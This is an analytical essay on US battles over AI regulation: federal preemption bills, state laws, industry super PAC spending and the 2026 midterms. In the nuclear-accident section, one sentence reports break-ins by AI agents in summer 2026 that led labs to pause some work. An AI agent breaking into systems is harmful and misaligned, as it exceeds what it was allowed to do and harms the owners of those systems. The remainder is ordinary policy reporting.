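A company that sells one model nationwide has to obey the AI laws of every state. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws, which would have taken federal money from states that kept enforcing them. *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025), which opposes the moratorium, reports that Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed removing it from the budget bill, and that the Senate agreed on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed.

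On 11 December Trump tried to block state AI laws without Congress. He ordered the Justice Department to create a task force whose only job is to challenge them, and he made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. But a president can't cancel a state law by himself. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) quotes critics from both parties, including Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who said, "An executive order can't block states." By May the Commerce Department's review of state laws had stalled, as had related work at two other agencies.

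In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a four-page framework. The framework is only a recommendation, so it does not override any state law.

States kept passing AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites a count of 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, out of 1,134 bills, by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for technology companies. In May 2026 the CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for the most advanced models.

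Accelerationists did better in Colorado, which had passed one of the country's most sweeping AI laws in 2024. By May 2026 the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were challenging it in court. Before any judge ruled, the state replaced the law with one that relies mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Butler's organisation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not be the only reason for the change, since Colorado's governor had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it. Still, the episode suggests that federal pressure can weaken state laws even if it can't erase them.

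### From a ten-year freeze to a floor

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. States could still have regulated how people use it. In exchange for the ban, the biggest developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

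According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, through weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or harmful action without proper human oversight. That includes disasters far smaller than human extinction.

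Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. The FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and it would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

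Democrats won control of Congress before that could happen. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version based on "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. If the federal law required an audit every year and New York required one every six months, New York's rule would still apply, and a company operating nationwide would have to follow it.

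| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | What developers would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Cruz's moratorium | States that enforced them within ten years would lose money | Nothing new |
| June 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan's draft | No state rules on how companies build AI for three years | Safety plans, audits, incident reports |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | No new state duties in three areas | Safety plans, audits, incident reports |
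| November 2026 | Trahan's revision | Stricter state laws survive | The same, with more reporting and new audits of AI that helps build AI |

At the start of December, Trahan had still not released the full text, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him.

The industry's position in these negotiations has steadily worsened, partly because of delay. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) quotes Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, warning in May that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption", because states keep passing different laws. The Republicans' loss of the House also weakened the industry's position by giving Trahan much more power to rewrite the bill.

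### Is stalling a losing game?

In April 2026, Leicht made a broader argument against delay. He is fairly pro-AI, and he thinks accelerationists are damaging their own cause by blocking rules without proposing any. He considers three time scales.

Leicht argues that in the long run, people who insist that no law is necessary can't also help write a good one, so when the public demands rules, Congress will take them from somebody else. In the medium term, he expects the least careful companies to release harmful products that basic rules might have prevented, and each scandal to turn more voters against the industry. He notes that abilities usually become widely available about nine months after the leading models first have them, so he finds it quite plausible that people will see serious misuse before the 2028 presidential election. He also predicts that moderate politicians who took the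 industry's side will enter the 2028 primaries without a law they can point to, and that populists in both parties will attack them for taking tech money. He expects the accelerationist position to crumble around then.

Leicht wants accelerationists to support a fairly broad law soon after the midterms, one that includes help for workers and some outside oversight. He also wants donors to reward moderates who vote for it, rather than attack politicians who want rules. He admits he doesn't know what such a moderate should say when debating a rival who wants to pause AI.

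Trahan's revision fits his first prediction, because accelerationists' allies may no longer have much say over the text. But one of those allies, Obernolte, co-wrote the earlier version. Leading the Future, the industry's main election group, backed him in his primary.

Whether companies gain by stalling depends on how likely harsh rules are and whether a mild law would prevent them. Suppose the industry loses 1 point a year under a mild law and 4 under a harsh one. If companies accept a mild law now and it lasts ten years, they lose 10 points. If they stall for two years, then face a harsh law for the remaining eight with probability q and no law otherwise, they lose 32q points on average. Stalling is better for them when q is below about 31%.

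That calculation assumes that a mild law would rule out a harsh one. If it only halved the chance of a harsh law, the break-even would rise to 50%. If it didn't lower the chance at all, stalling would always be better. The accelerationists' best reply to Leicht is that a mild law might not prevent a harsh one. They fear that campaigners would treat a mild law as a first step, and that early rules are hard to repeal.

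The recent record doesn't support the second fear very well. Trump cancelled Biden's order in a day, and Colorado replaced its law two years after passing it. Obernolte and Trahan's draft rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. But none of these rules had been in force for long, and a law that supports a large agency and a profession of auditors might be much harder to remove.

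### Did accidents end American reactor orders?

The cautious side has another argument that appeals to accelerationists' self-interest. A serious AI disaster could do to AI what Chernobyl did to nuclear power, by frightening the public so badly that governments stop development for decades. Statistics showing that nuclear power is safer than coal did little to reassure people who had seen the accident on television. On this argument, accelerationists should accept reasonable safety rules now, because the rules make a disaster less likely and so protect the industry from a much longer halt. Rao's case for pacing also relies on a public backlash, but the Chernobyl argument applies to all safety rules, even those that don't slow development.

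The American history of nuclear power is a poor fit because reactor orders had almost stopped before the accidents. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978. The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, happened in March 1979. By the time of Chernobyl, seven years later, American utilities were no longer ordering reactors.

The causes of the collapse were mostly financial. Utilities had expected demand for electricity to keep growing by about 7% a year, but growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil shock. High interest rates made it expensive to borrow for a project that might take ten years. Reactors also cost far more to build than utilities had planned, even those finished before the accident. Utilities eventually cancelled almost every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

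Regulation accounts for some of the extra cost of building nuclear plants. In 1971 a federal court made the nuclear regulator carry out full environmental reviews, and safety requirements kept changing during construction. An accelerationist could therefore argue that rules did more damage than accidents. People still disagree about how much of the extra cost came from rules rather than bad management and unfamiliar designs.

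Three Mile Island did make things worse. Dozens of reactors were still under construction, and new safety requirements delayed many of them and raised their costs. The accident probably also helped keep utilities from ordering new reactors when borrowing became cheaper. Even so, American plants produced more than twice as much nuclear electricity in 1990 as in 1980, because utilities finished reactors they had already started.

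A later case also suggests that cost mattered more. In February 2012, less than a year after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, American regulators approved two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Its owners finished them about seven years late, for more than $30 billion instead of the expected $14 billion or so. Few utilities have wanted to take on a similar project since.

Italy is a much better example of how a disaster can end an industry, even in another country. In 1987, about a year and a half after Chernobyl, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and by 1990 the country had closed its last reactor. An accelerationist can answer with Mechanize's point about substitutes, since Italy could buy electricity from its neighbours.

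American utilities had lost interest in reactors before the accident, but customers still want AI, so a disaster would have to stop AI with almost no help from falling demand. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their work for weeks rather than decades. But these were small accidents, and people might react very differently to one that killed thousands.

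### Eight million dollars against one candidate

Leading the Future is a super PAC that set out to make politicians afraid of regulating AI. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leicht calls the group accelerationist, while the group talks about innovation and competition with China. It funds two affiliates, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Its founders copied the model from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that spent heavily in 2024 against candidates unfriendly to the industry.

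The group chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, wrote the state's safety law for advanced AI and was running for Congress in Manhattan. In *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) thought that Bores was far from the frontrunner when the attacks began, and that they initially helped him by making him famous. Think Big later spent about $8 million against him, and in June he lost the primary to Micah Lasher.

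Public First, a rival network that supports stricter rules, spent $15 million on Bores's behalf, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Its founders are two former members of Congress, one from each party, and Anthropic is a major donor, so both sides had commercial money. Bores lost with nearly twice as much outside AI money behind him as against him, so his defeat doesn't show that AI money decides elections. It also doesn't show that the attacks failed, because he might have won without them.

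Leicht thinks this uncertainty is a problem for the group even if it did beat Bores, because politicians will only fear attacks that clearly end careers. Federal filings collected in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* show almost no spending against any other candidate, so the threat depends on one disputed case.

The Bores race also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected. In October the investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again. If Brockman withdrew because of the Bores race, the group may have lost three times as much in donations as it spent on the attack.

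### How much money was there?

Published totals for Leading the Future range from about $50 million to $140 million. Most of them are compatible, because they count different things:

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $50.3 million | Money the main committee received from August to December 2025 |
| $75.5 million | Money the main committee had raised by 31 March 2026 |
| $80.8 million | Money the main committee and its two affiliates reported for the whole election cycle, as of late November |
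| $125 million | The group's claim for the second half of 2025, including affiliates and nonprofits |
| $140 million | The group's claim by April 2026, including affiliates |

The first figure comes from Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its filing with the Federal Election Commission. It lists $25 million from Andreessen's firm a16z, which the committee attributes equally to him and his co-founder Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from Brockman and his wife. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000, and the rest was bank interest. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million early in 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

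The group's claim of $140 million is about $64 million more than its main committee had reported by the end of March. Some of the difference may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Some may only have been promised, since NDTV Profit describes the $140 million as "committed", while Axios says the group announced that it had raised it. Outsiders can't tell how much of the gap each explains.

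The spending totals also differ. Citation Needed counts $37.3 million that the super PACs spent directly supporting or opposing federal candidates, while NDTV Profit puts the group's total at at least $54 million. The larger figure probably includes state races and general advertising. For example, the group spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida.

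### Safe seats and lost bets

Leading the Future did well in the midterms by its own preferred measure. At least 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it supported won, or about 85%, compared with 10 of the 17 that Public First supported, or about 59%.

But many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats and would have won anyway, so a high win rate wouldn't show that the group changed any results. Most of its candidates in competitive November races lost, according to WIRED reporting summarized in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The group's committees spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost with 46.5% of the vote. The $5.2 million they spent supporting her was about a seventh of their direct federal spending. Two Republican candidates for the House, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout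 in North Carolina, also lost after American Mission spent more than $500,000 on their campaigns.

Leading the Future had always concentrated on primaries, where voters know less about the candidates and an advertisement may have more influence. TechCrunch put its primary spending at $27.4 million, as cited in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Its record in primaries looks good. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates it supported had won and only one had lost, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu. Fortune (2026) had reported in March that the AI and cryptocurrency industries "lost often" in Illinois, but that description covered both industries. The group's only primary defeat by July was in Illinois, where it backed Jesse Jackson Jr.

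Winning candidates don't always side with their donors. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who got about $1.1 million in support, called for federal guardrails after his victory. Donalds came out in favour of state AI regulation that the group's funders oppose. Accelerationists can answer that they didn't donate to buy complete agreement. They still have access to sympathetic politicians in both parties, which helps when Congress is negotiating the details of a bill.

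### Was it AI, or was it the price of petrol?

In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote. Two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. These figures look very bad for accelerationists, and some Democrats concluded that voters had given them a mandate to regulate.

The first figure doesn't show that AI mattered more to voters than prices or healthcare, because voters can call many issues major factors. Fortune (2026) reported just after Bores lost that when the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked about 39 issues earlier in the year, AI came 29th, although its importance had grown faster than that of any other issue. The exit-poll question also combined AI with data centres, so it may have counted people who were angry that a data centre had raised their electricity bill but had no opinion about superintelligence.

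Democrats also had a very good night for reasons unrelated to AI. Voters were unhappy about the economy and Trump's war against Iran, which had pushed up petrol prices, according to Bangladesh Chronicle's *US midterm results*. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said his party had won on affordability. Graham's defeat fits this explanation. Trump had carried South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, but Republicans also lost a Senate seat in Kansas, which he had carried by about 16. The Nation's *8 Takeaways From Progressives’ Biggest Night in a Generation* also lists Iowa, Ohio and Texas.

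A fair test would compare Republicans who got AI money with similar Republicans in similar seats who didn't, but Leading the Future backed too few candidates in close races for that comparison to show much. Primaries, where the group did best, avoid the problem of swings between parties, which can't decide a contest within one party.

Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, which companies need to build larger models. Voters were deciding on the buildings rather than choosing a party, so the results show real opposition to this part of AI development. They are weaker evidence of whether the same people would support a licence for advanced models.

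General support for AI rules predates the election and doesn't depend on it. In September 2025, Gallup found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a Pew survey in which Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. It is easy to agree with a pollster, and many of these people may never vote on the issue, but a politician who wants to regulate AI has little reason to fear public opposition.

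### What a minority can still block

Democrats will have 56 of the 100 senators in January, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, as a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out right after the election. If Trump vetoed an AI bill, overriding him would take 67 senators and about 290 members of the House, so the bill's supporters would have to win over 11 Republican senators and around 31 Republican representatives. Accelerationists can therefore probably block a strict federal law until Trump leaves office in January 2029, unless he changes his mind or Congress attaches AI rules to a bill he has to sign.

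They can't pass the law they want, though, because preemption would need Democratic votes too. While Congress does nothing, states remain free to act, and many have shifted politically away from the industry. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have gained full control of six more state governments. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill on safety plans and incident reports that he withdrew earlier in 2026. Deadlock in Congress, which once looked like an accelerationist victory, may now lead to stricter state rules than the federal bargain of June would have allowed.

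The CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, has adjusted his tone. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he told a panel on 1 December, "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective." He said he wanted consistent national rules. A federal floor would not provide them if several large states went above it in different ways, so he would still need to offer Democrats something in exchange for a ceiling.

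Accelerationists also hope that voters will change their minds as AI helps people get better medical care or start businesses. There is little sign of this so far. In March, 57% of voters told NBC that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and in November two-thirds of respondents to a slightly different question expected more harm than good. Leicht thinks opinion hasn't improved because people find it easy to blame AI for harms but seldom credit it for benefits. A famous cure could change that quickly, and nobody can rule one out before 2028.

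Some accelerationists may not need to win over voters. Fiefia objected to freezing state laws for three years because "three years is a lifetime in AI". If he is right, two more years without a federal law would greatly help anyone who wants superintelligence soon. Leicht calls stalling a losing game because he expects harsh rules eventually, but an accelerationist who expects superintelligence by 2028 could accept that forecast and still prefer to stall, since the rules would come too late to stop it.
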